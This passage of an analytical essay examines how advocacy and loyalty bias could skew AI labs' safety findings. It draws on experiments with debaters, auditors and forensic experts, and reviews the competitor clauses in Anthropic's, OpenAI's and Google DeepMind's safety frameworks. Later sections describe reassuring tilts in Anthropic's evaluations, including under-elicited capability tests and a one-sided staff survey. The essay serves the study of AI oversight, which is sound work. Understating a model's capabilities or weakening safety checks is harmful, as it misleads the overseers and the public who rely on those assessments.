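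At the start of the tournament, debaters on the two sides had the same beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, each side leaning towards the facts that suited its case. They were also 6 points apart on how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the other simultaneous debates, whose results did not depend on their own skill. The side they argued had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate, and a small effect afterwards.

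Hearing opposing arguments for an hour barely narrowed the gaps between the two sides. After the debates, the gap was 5 points on facts and 8 on the other debates. The debaters had been listening, since they could think of 3.5 opposing arguments on average, up from 2.8. In a survey on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap on facts was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates.

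To compare studies, researchers divide the gap between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. On that scale, the debaters' gap was 0.26 for facts and 0.23 for the other debates. The average over all three measures was 0.18, about a fifth of the 0.87 that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for seven laboratory studies. Without the charities, the average would be a little over a quarter of the laboratory figure. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish striking results more readily, and that laboratory researchers choose cases that leave plenty of room for disagreement. They knew of an exact replication for only one of the earlier studies, the 1995 lawsuit experiment.

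The effect also varied a lot by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. A judgment about whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold might be unusually easy or unusually hard to bias, and we can't tell which from the debaters' average.

### Auditors, tax advisers and forensic experts

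Professionals have training, standards and a reputation to lose, so they might do better than students. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in the company. Both groups then decided whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

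Across five cases, the auditors working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference was small, but the task resembles judging a safety finding more closely than most of the others here, because a trained person decides whether someone else's proposed conclusion meets an ambiguous standard.

The evidence is thin, though. If the role had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap this wide about one time in 27. When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, those hired by the company again favoured it, but Moore and colleagues did not count the difference as statistically significant. The test statistic they print would make it just statistically significant, so one of their figures is probably a misprint. There was also no neutral group, so the company's auditors may have been too lenient or the investor's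 auditors too strict.

The auditors had reasons to be wary. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Moore and colleagues find it striking that such a weak prompt influenced such wary people, who never met a client or had to justify an answer. But the form's title may also have revealed what the researchers were looking for.

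Two further experiments separated the effects of loyalty and money, which helps distinguish an advocacy threat from a self-interest threat. In groups of four, 224 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenters their own valuation of the company. They earned $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

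In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned more if their client got a better price, some hoped for a tip from the client, and some got a flat $9. The payment scheme made no significant difference to their private valuations. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money.

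The second experiment is more informative because every agent got the flat fee, so none gained anything by favouring a client. The private valuations were still $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers'. Getting to know the client for a few minutes beforehand did not significantly increase the bias.

The agents knew their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. In the experiment that varied their pay, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. When every agent got the flat fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' valuations were that close. Someone at a lab who admits to a slight bias and tries to allow for it may therefore correct far too little.

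A preference can also affect which evidence a professional looks for. In 1999 the accounting researchers Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker reported experiments in which tax professionals searched for court cases relevant to a client's problem. The professionals knew what the client wanted and concentrated on cases that supported it. They then overestimated the strength of the client's position and gave advice that was too aggressive. An adviser who searched this way could weigh every case they found fairly and still be wrong, because they had missed the unfavorable ones. A lab team that looks for errors only in alarming test results has the same problem.

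The most worrying result for AI labs is that experts tended to favour the side they thought they were working for, even when they used a formal scoring system. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk instruments. They misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, several times the gap among the debaters.

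The gap between the two sides' scores was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which relies heavily on the scorer's judgment, than on a scale that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions. This is what one would expect if sympathies affect scores most when scoring requires judgment. Still, the experiment compared two opposing sides, so the distance from either side to a neutral score is probably smaller than 0.85. The experts may also have hoped for more work from whoever they thought had hired them, so the gap may reflect financial interest as well as loyalty.

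### Does a good cause make people less careful?

Most of the people in these experiments had a client. The research is weaker on people committed to a cause, as lab staff who accept the mission rationale are.

Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely reported in 2013 that people cheated more on simple tasks when somebody else benefited too, and more again as the number of beneficiaries grew. The participants apparently found this cheating easier to justify and felt less guilty about it. The result is limited evidence about AI labs, although the cheating resembles acting on the mission rationale. Cheating is deliberate, whereas the worry about labs' safety findings is mostly about sincere mistakes. The beneficiaries were also a few other participants, not humanity as a whole, and the cheaters often gained too. Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers,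 and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies misconduct, and Harvard's finding did not concern this paper, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the original.

The closest thing to a study of how a cause can distort science comes from obesity research. In 2010 Mark Cope and David Allison coined the term "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that people consider righteous. They examined how later papers cited two well-known studies of sugary drinks and found that most made the evidence against the drinks sound stronger than it was. Nobody had assigned the scientists who wrote those later papers a side, and many of them presumably had no money at stake.

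Cope and Allison did not run an experiment, however. They could show that the citations were inaccurate, but had to guess at the motive. Scientists also misquote each other for other reasons, such as copying a citation from another paper without reading the original. Both men disclosed that they had received money from food and drink companies, so a reader could suspect them of bias too. And in their example, commitment to a good cause led people to overstate a danger. If white hat bias exists at AI labs, it could just as easily lead a safety researcher to exaggerate what a model can do.

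An experiment on police interviews tests the effect of belief more directly. As Autor describes it, Saul Kassin and colleagues (2003) had participants play detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft of $100. They told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Those told 80% judged suspects guilty more often. That isn't necessarily a bias, because anyone who knows that most suspects are guilty should be more willing to believe that a particular suspect is.

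People who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence. Suspects apparently sounded more defensive when questioned by a detective who expected guilt. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. If it is real, an assessor's expectations can affect the evidence itself, and an outside reviewer who reads only the lab's own test results may inherit those expectations.

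### What makes the bias smaller?

Telling people about the bias does very little to reduce it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which bargainers who had learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) summarises an unpublished study by Dan Simon and colleagues, in which people asked to investigate a university cheating case for one side still favoured that side despite being told to be fair and objective.

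Spamann reminded half of the students in his last two classes that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder. It was 31 points among students from all classes who got their roles on the day and saw no reminder. The margins of error are so wide that the reminder might have helped a lot or not at all.

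Paying more for accuracy didn't clearly reduce the bias either. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from €5 to €50, the gap on facts didn't change. The gap on the other debates fell from 9 points to 5, but that drop could have been chance. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller gap on facts, about 4 points against 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased about who would win the other debates.

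The best result comes from having people list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked 23 of the 49 pairs to do this before negotiating. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from about $22,000 to less than $5,000. The study was small, and the researchers also told each side which way people in its position usually err, so some students may have adjusted their predictions without thinking much about weaknesses.

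Colleagues can help as well. In 2002 the accounting researcher Ronald King published an experiment in which people played managers and auditors. Managers could send the auditors boastful messages, which led the auditors to trust them too much. But when the auditors belonged to a group of their own, the social pressure to follow its norms cancelled the bias. King was answering the claim that psychology makes auditor independence impossible, and his result is good evidence against it. Whether this is reassuring about AI labs depends on what the group values. A safety team might keep its members from being swayed by the company's hopes if it takes pride in catching dangerous models rather than in the company.

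The need to justify a judgment keeps assessors honest only under rather demanding conditions, according to the standard review of the research, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in 1999. People think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their answer. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their judgments towards it. In an example cited by Moore and colleagues, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm.

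An employee who drafts a Risk Report for Dario Amodei meets some of these conditions, because Amodei is well informed and has good reason to ask. But everyone at Anthropic must have a good idea of what he thinks about staying at the frontier.

### What carries over to AI labs

The experiments with auditors and forensic experts apply best to AI labs, because trained people were using a standard that left room for judgment. They add evidence that training and a formal scoring system don't remove the bias. The agents on a flat fee were biased even though they had nothing to gain, which makes it hard to argue that an advocacy threat is really just a self-interest threat.

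The effects probably matter only in close decisions. The debaters' gap on facts was between two opposing sides, and a lab's assessors are on only one, so suppose their estimates shift by half the gap, or 3.5 points. An unbiased estimate of 27% would then become 23.5%, below the 25% limit from the earlier example, and the lab would release a model it should have held back. A shift as large as the one among the forensic experts would affect many more decisions.

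Experimenters tell people which side to argue, but a safety researcher's side is less obvious. A researcher whose job is to find dangerous abilities in a model spends the day building the case that it is dangerous. If arguing a position makes people believe it, this researcher may overestimate the risk, while an executive who spends the day defending the company may underestimate it. The two biases might partly cancel out when they discuss the report, but only if the researcher's view counts as much as the executive's.

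Lab staff choose their side, and many believed in it before they arrived, so an assigned role is a poor imitation of their situation. The nearest comparison is with the debaters' own politics, which Schwardmann and colleagues measured separately. Before the debates, debaters' political leanings were associated with a gap of about 4.6 points in their beliefs about facts, compared with 7 points from spending 15 minutes preparing an assigned side. After an hour of debate, the political gap had fallen to 1.4 points, while the gap between the assigned sides was still about 5. The debaters were mostly left-leaning students, so their politics may not have differed enough for a fair test. But the pattern suggests that a conviction weakens under argument unless people have to keep arguing for it. If so, an employee who privately thinks Anthropic should lead is less of a worry than one who has to say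 so every week, which is roughly what the accountants' definition of an advocacy threat implies.

The stakes also differ. Nobody in these experiments thought that a wrong answer might kill people, and the effect of a €50 bonus is weak evidence of how carefully someone would think if it might. Fear of a catastrophe could make lab staff far more careful than any debater. But they also have a stronger incentive than $3 to conclude that it is safe to proceed, since many of them own shares in the company and believe that a delay would be dangerous too.

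Labs also spend more than half an hour on a finding and have more than one person work on it. Most of the experiments had nothing like a lab's review process, so they may overstate how much of an individual's bias would survive into a published report. How much review helps depends on whether the reviewers share the author's hopes, and the experiments with randomly assigned sides deliberately ruled out such shared hopes.

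A lab could test its own assessors fairly cheaply by adapting Murrie's design. It would give them all the same anonymised test results, tell half that the model was their employer's and half that it was a rival's, and ask whether the model had crossed a threshold. If the first group more often said it had not, some kind of loyalty would be affecting their judgment. Adding outside reviewers who want the lab to stay ahead but own no shares in it would help to separate the effect of believing in the lab's cause from that of having a financial interest in it.

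## How do safety frameworks take rivals into account?

How much harm a biased finding can do depends on what the lab has promised to do in response. If a lab must stop training once its assessors find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, that finding has large consequences. If the lab may continue because its rivals are continuing, the finding matters less and staff have less reason to skew it. Such a competitor clause therefore affects both how dangerous a model the lab may release and how honest the lab is likely to be about the danger. Anthropic has rewritten its clause twice since 2023, each time giving rivals a larger role.

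### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the company's security measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It made one exception for what other developers might do: in an "extreme emergency", it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons in public as far as possible.

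An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards did not count. In a footnote on that case, Anthropic said it could move a model to a less dangerous class if, say, the world's defences against biological weapons improved, but not because other companies' models had become just as dangerous. The fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception applied if another frontier developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it would acknowledge the overall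 risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The 2023 footnote had mentioned a rogue state, but the new clause covered any competitor with worse safeguards. Anthropic had now accepted the kind of reasoning that the earlier footnote ruled out. Few readers probably noticed, because the new clause was also a footnote, attached to a sentence about how the company amends the policy. On the first page, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

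### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the argument about rivals from a footnote to the introduction. It presents the mission rationale as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, Anthropic argued, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

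The company then separated the safeguards it would carry out whatever anyone else did from those the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 2.2, a model at that level needed at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Version 3.0 includes roughly that standard of security only among its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all its critical development work, which AI would check for problems, and reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections against chemical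 and biological weapons.

Anthropic also removed the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund point out that the old commitments were also conditional, because of the escape clause. The company's default used to be strong safeguards, which it would lower if competitors failed to match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

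The choice between the two defaults matters because labs know little about each other's unreleased models and security, and the default determines what happens when nobody is sure. If everyone knew exactly what every lab was doing, the two defaults might lead to much the same safeguards.

### When Anthropic must still wait

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in an appendix. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, they cover three situations:

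| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
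| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, where the measurements have been very close. In its November filing, Anthropic found that it had met this threshold, so the two promises to delay may already apply.

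The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, which is the one the mission rationale describes, though it may still choose to. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July it said it "would strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix doesn't cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November. The pause shows that Anthropic could use this freedom, but it had made no promise to pause that anyone could have held it to.

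To know whether these promises require it to wait, Anthropic now has to judge how far behind its competitors are and how careful they are. It admits that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgment. The standards of proof all favour going ahead, since Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

People who hold the mission rationale already tend to think that rivals are close behind and careless. Under a policy like this, Anthropic has no duty to use its lead for safety if rivals are close behind, and no duty to wait until it matches the others if even one of them is careless. Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic's low opinion of its competitors therefore matters more, because that opinion could now affect whether Anthropic may proceed.

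### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old one, but with stricter conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to back this up.

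Anthropic's old clause did not require it to stay more protective than the rival, and applied even to a rival that was only on track to cross a threshold. OpenAI's rule does include that requirement, but it is weaker than it sounds because it compares OpenAI with the lab that has misbehaved. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The only other constraint would be OpenAI's own judgment of whether this meaningfully increased the overall risk.

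Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit in that passage to confirming what a rival has done or to staying ahead of that rival on safety.

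Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore looks much like what Google DeepMind published a year earlier. The race-to-the-top theory would have predicted that Google DeepMind would follow Anthropic.

### Why small marginal risks add up

All these clauses rely on some version of the marginal risk argument. Anthropic defines this as the argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

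Suppose five labs each have a model with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Any one of the labs can truthfully say that the other four already create a risk of more than 11%, and that its own model adds less than three percentage points.

Now suppose that one lab relaxes its safeguards to keep up, and its risk doubles to 6%. The total rises from about 14% to 17%. The lab's leaders may decide that keeping a careful company at the frontier justifies the extra three points. But the leaders of the other four labs can reason the same way. If all five relax their safeguards, each adds only a little risk, but the total reaches 27%.

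When risks overlap instead of adding up, the argument from marginal risk is more accurate but also more misleading. A terrorist, for example, needs only one model that will help. If five labs' models would all help, any one lab would prevent almost nothing by making its own refuse, so each lab's marginal risk is close to zero. All five could correctly report that their own model makes almost no difference, even though together the models make an attack much easier. A lab therefore can't tell how large the total risk is from its own marginal risk.

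The word "unavoidably" also implies that what rivals do is fixed, whereas the theory of a race to the top assumes that rivals follow Anthropic's lead. If one other lab copies the lab that relaxed its safeguards, the total in the example becomes 19%, so the decision made it five points worse rather than three.

### Who has to approve

Anthropic has two sets of extra rules for decisions that depend on marginal risk. The milder set applies if the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. In its Risk Report, the company must then compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing, including "considerations related to our mission", and describe what it has done to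 warn the public and encourage regulation.

The stricter rule applies when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the report, which they otherwise only receive. (Williams and Freund describe the approval rule as covering any decision partly based on marginal risk, but the policy's wording is narrower.)

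In one respect these rules are what the problem calls for, because they put the mission rationale in the decision, where it belongs, and require the company to write it down. An assessor who knows that the report will have a section on competitors has less excuse for quietly adjusting the risk estimate to account for them.

The weak point is the line between "partly" and "a major role". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer presumably has a large say in whether their own approval and the chief executive's are enough. The company could also be tempted to find that the industry-wide risk isn't high, because then none of the extra rules applies.

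Approval by the board and the trust probably protects better against self-interest than against advocacy. If the trust's members think Anthropic's mission requires it to stay at the frontier, they may find an argument from marginal risk as persuasive as the chief executive does.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

The best evidence that a safety framework can put pressure on findings comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the company's own policy. When version 3.0 came out, he published a long explanation in a personal capacity. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it.

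He said the problem was the higher thresholds. People generally understood the old policy to mean that once a model reached them, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time, so the company would have to pause, potentially for years, or put so much into security that the effect would be similar to a pause. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years.

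Staff knew that finding a model had crossed a capability threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished the situation were different.

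Other evidence fits this. Williams and Freund list the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of the old research thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It is especially hard for an honest assessor to stay impartial when the finding is subjective and one answer would badly hurt the lab.

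Karnofsky attributes the pressure to the rule's consequences, which he thought would have been dire for both Anthropic and the world. Either harm would have given staff a reason to avoid a pause, so his account is good evidence of pressure on findings but doesn't show how much of it was an advocacy threat and how much was self-interest.

The mission rationale may still have made a difference of its own. An employee who thought that a pause by Anthropic would make the world safer would have had a strong reason to resist the company's financial interest. Karnofsky expected a lone pause, in the political climate of the time, to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its competitors raise money and hire. Someone who believes that has much less to set against the financial pressure. (He did not rule out that a pause might be right in other circumstances.)

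He wanted the policy changed and had a reason to emphasize the pressure, since it was one of his main arguments. But the pressure is also embarrassing to disclose about one's employer, which makes his account of it more credible. His opinion that nobody made unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because he was advising on the policy he was writing about and, like the agents in the valuation experiments, may have underestimated how much his role influenced him.

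He did not think strict rules always do this. He believed the old policy had made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into bypassing their safeguards) on subjects such as biological weapons. That goal was difficult but achievable, so staff across the company worked towards it. He thought the same kind of rule distorted the company's priorities and risk assessments when compliance looked impossible. He compared this to running, where people go faster when they try to beat their personal best than when they try for a world record. Version 3.0 accordingly has a public list of non-binding safety goals that are ambitious but achievable.

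### Does admitting the argument make findings more honest?

Karnofsky favors the new policy because he thinks people find it easier to be honest about a risk when honesty doesn't trigger a penalty they consider unreasonable. Under the old policy, he expected the company to argue constantly that its models were below a threshold or that its safeguards met the standard. In a Risk Report, the company only has to describe the risk, whatever it is.

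Williams and Freund reached a similar view, with reservations. Their first reaction was rather negative, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They then considered Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow.

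Their objection to the escape clause also applies to the new policy, though. Anthropic can still justify a risky decision by arguing that its marginal risk is small, and it has the same incentive to understate that risk, but it must now show more of its reasoning. Their list also leaves out the option of keeping the promise and letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz say that the change removed a restraint and broke trust. The early documents strongly support the complaint about trust. Karnofsky calls the old commitments to pause "implied", but in 2023 Anthropic wrote "We commit to pause training", with an exception only for an extreme emergency. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

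Both sides may be right about the restraint, but in different cases. In the earlier example, the highest risk the lab should accept was 5%, or 25% once it counted the rival. Suppose the lab has promised to ignore its rivals. Its limit is then 5%. If an assessor believes the risk is 15% and reports that, the lab must hold the model back. Colleagues who accept the mission rationale will think this is a mistake, but the lab can release the model only if she reports a risk below 5%. If the lab drops the promise and openly adopts the 25% limit, she can report 15% and the lab will release the model.

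Suppose ten such cases come up, and she would have reported honestly in eight. With the promise, the lab holds back eight models, releases two and misleads the public about those two. Without it, the lab releases all ten and tells the truth about each. Someone who accepts the argument about rivals will prefer the second policy for both its releases and its honesty, because they think the lab should have released all ten, while someone who rejects the argument has to weigh eight risky releases against two false reports. The dispute over honesty is therefore partly a dispute over the mission rationale, and unsurprisingly, people inside Anthropic tend to see the change as an improvement.

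Karnofsky's own account supports the critics a little. If Anthropic's judgments were reasonable, as he believes, then the old rule had not yet corrupted its findings, and the company gave up a restraint that was still working. He would answer that the hardest thresholds were still ahead and the pressure was bound to grow. He also doubted that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. If he was right, the eight honest reports would have led the lab to rewrite its promise rather than hold back eight models.

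Williams and Freund were less worried than others for a similar reason, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they identify a drawback that the numbers don't measure. If a company stopped work because of a danger, governments might take that as a signal to act. They would not react the same way to a company that published a report calling the risk unacceptable and then explained why it was going ahead. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

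They think Anthropic could have promised more without harming its position. It could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. And if the real problem is that a lab loses ground to rivals by being careful alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that bind every lab. They think it has done too little of this, though they acknowledge that the politics are difficult.

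Karnofsky accepts as "fair as far as it goes" one of the critics' main points, that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he thinks rigid rules are worse, because nobody can foresee which ones will turn out to be wise. Bias is much harder to spot under a flexible policy, where the pressure is spread over many smaller judgments, such as how careful a competitor is or whether marginal risk played a "major" role. A strict rule concentrates that pressure on a single finding, where outsiders know what to look for.

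The new policy allows a rough test of Karnofsky's view. If he is right, Anthropic should now sometimes publish findings that would have been too burdensome to admit under the old policy. Its statement in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research may be an early example. But Anthropic had rewritten the definition of that threshold since the old policy, and meeting it no longer required security that could keep out a hostile state.

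## What do the labs' own close decisions show?

The labs' close decisions don't consistently favour proceeding. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a model as dangerous before anyone had established that it was, and both have delayed work even when this put them at some disadvantage. But outsiders who could see how Anthropic reached a reassuring finding have sometimes found that its questions, follow-ups or wording leaned towards reassurance. Either an advocacy threat or a company's ordinary wish to sell its products could produce that pattern.

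### What a tilt would look like

One convenient finding proves little about bias, because the evidence may have supported it. But a biased lab should show a pattern over many findings. Most of its close findings would favour going ahead, it would tend to change its criteria shortly before they would have constrained it, and outsiders with the same data would tend to reach stricter conclusions than its staff.

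All of these can also happen at an unbiased lab. Staff often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets near it. Outside reviewers may be stricter because missing a danger would hurt their reputation more than a false alarm would.

There are also very few cases to count. Suppose a lab publishes five close findings and all five favour proceeding. If each was equally likely to go either way, an unbiased lab would get this result about 3% of the time. If the evidence leaned slightly towards safety, so that a fair assessor would clear such a model 70% of the time, it would happen about 17% of the time. Labs also report mostly on models they have decided to use or release, so a model dropped early because it worried people may leave no published finding.

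### Claude Opus 4 and the footnote

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It applied its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, as a precaution. One would expect a lab that wants proof of danger before it acts to have held off on these safeguards.

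The safeguards were a real burden. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included checks on users who wanted special access, automatic filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and procedures for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Filters like these inevitably block some legitimate work.

ASL-3 also included a security standard for protecting the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic narrowed this standard eight days before the release. According to Anthropic's policy change log, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign government. From 14 May it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. A skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights for money would presumably have been covered before the change but not after.

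Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the timing is awkward because the company relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it. The change may even have made the precaution possible, since a strict standard is easier to apply voluntarily without its hardest part. Or the security team may have discovered, while preparing to meet the standard, that the footnote required something the team had never intended.

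The mission rationale doesn't explain the change very well, because people who fear careless rivals should especially want to stop an insider from selling those rivals a frontier model. A wish to release on time explains it better, although staff could have wanted that for the mission, the revenue or both.

Anthropic had reported some earlier lapses itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its new policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try repeatedly and keeping the best answer. This second lapse matters more, because a model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A test that allows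 one attempt can therefore make the model look much weaker than it would be when used by an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. The omission did make them look safer, but outsiders probably wouldn't have known about it if the company hadn't disclosed it.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule much out. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

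METR, which reviewed this part of the February Risk Report, got the survey questions from Anthropic. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

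Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic messaged only those five, because their answers had implied more risk. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

As in the example of the 40 volunteers, one-sided checking can mislead even if every correction is right. Suppose one person in five misunderstood the question, whichever answer they gave. Then one of the five alarming answers was a mistake, and so were about two of the 11 reassuring ones. Following up only with the five people who gave alarming answers corrects one error and leaves the other two.

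One of the five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem in its original review. It then wrote an updated version without the criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. METR didn't think this was inappropriate to mention, but thought it might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the threshold out. The key question also wasn't a neutral way to ask people what they expect, because it was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

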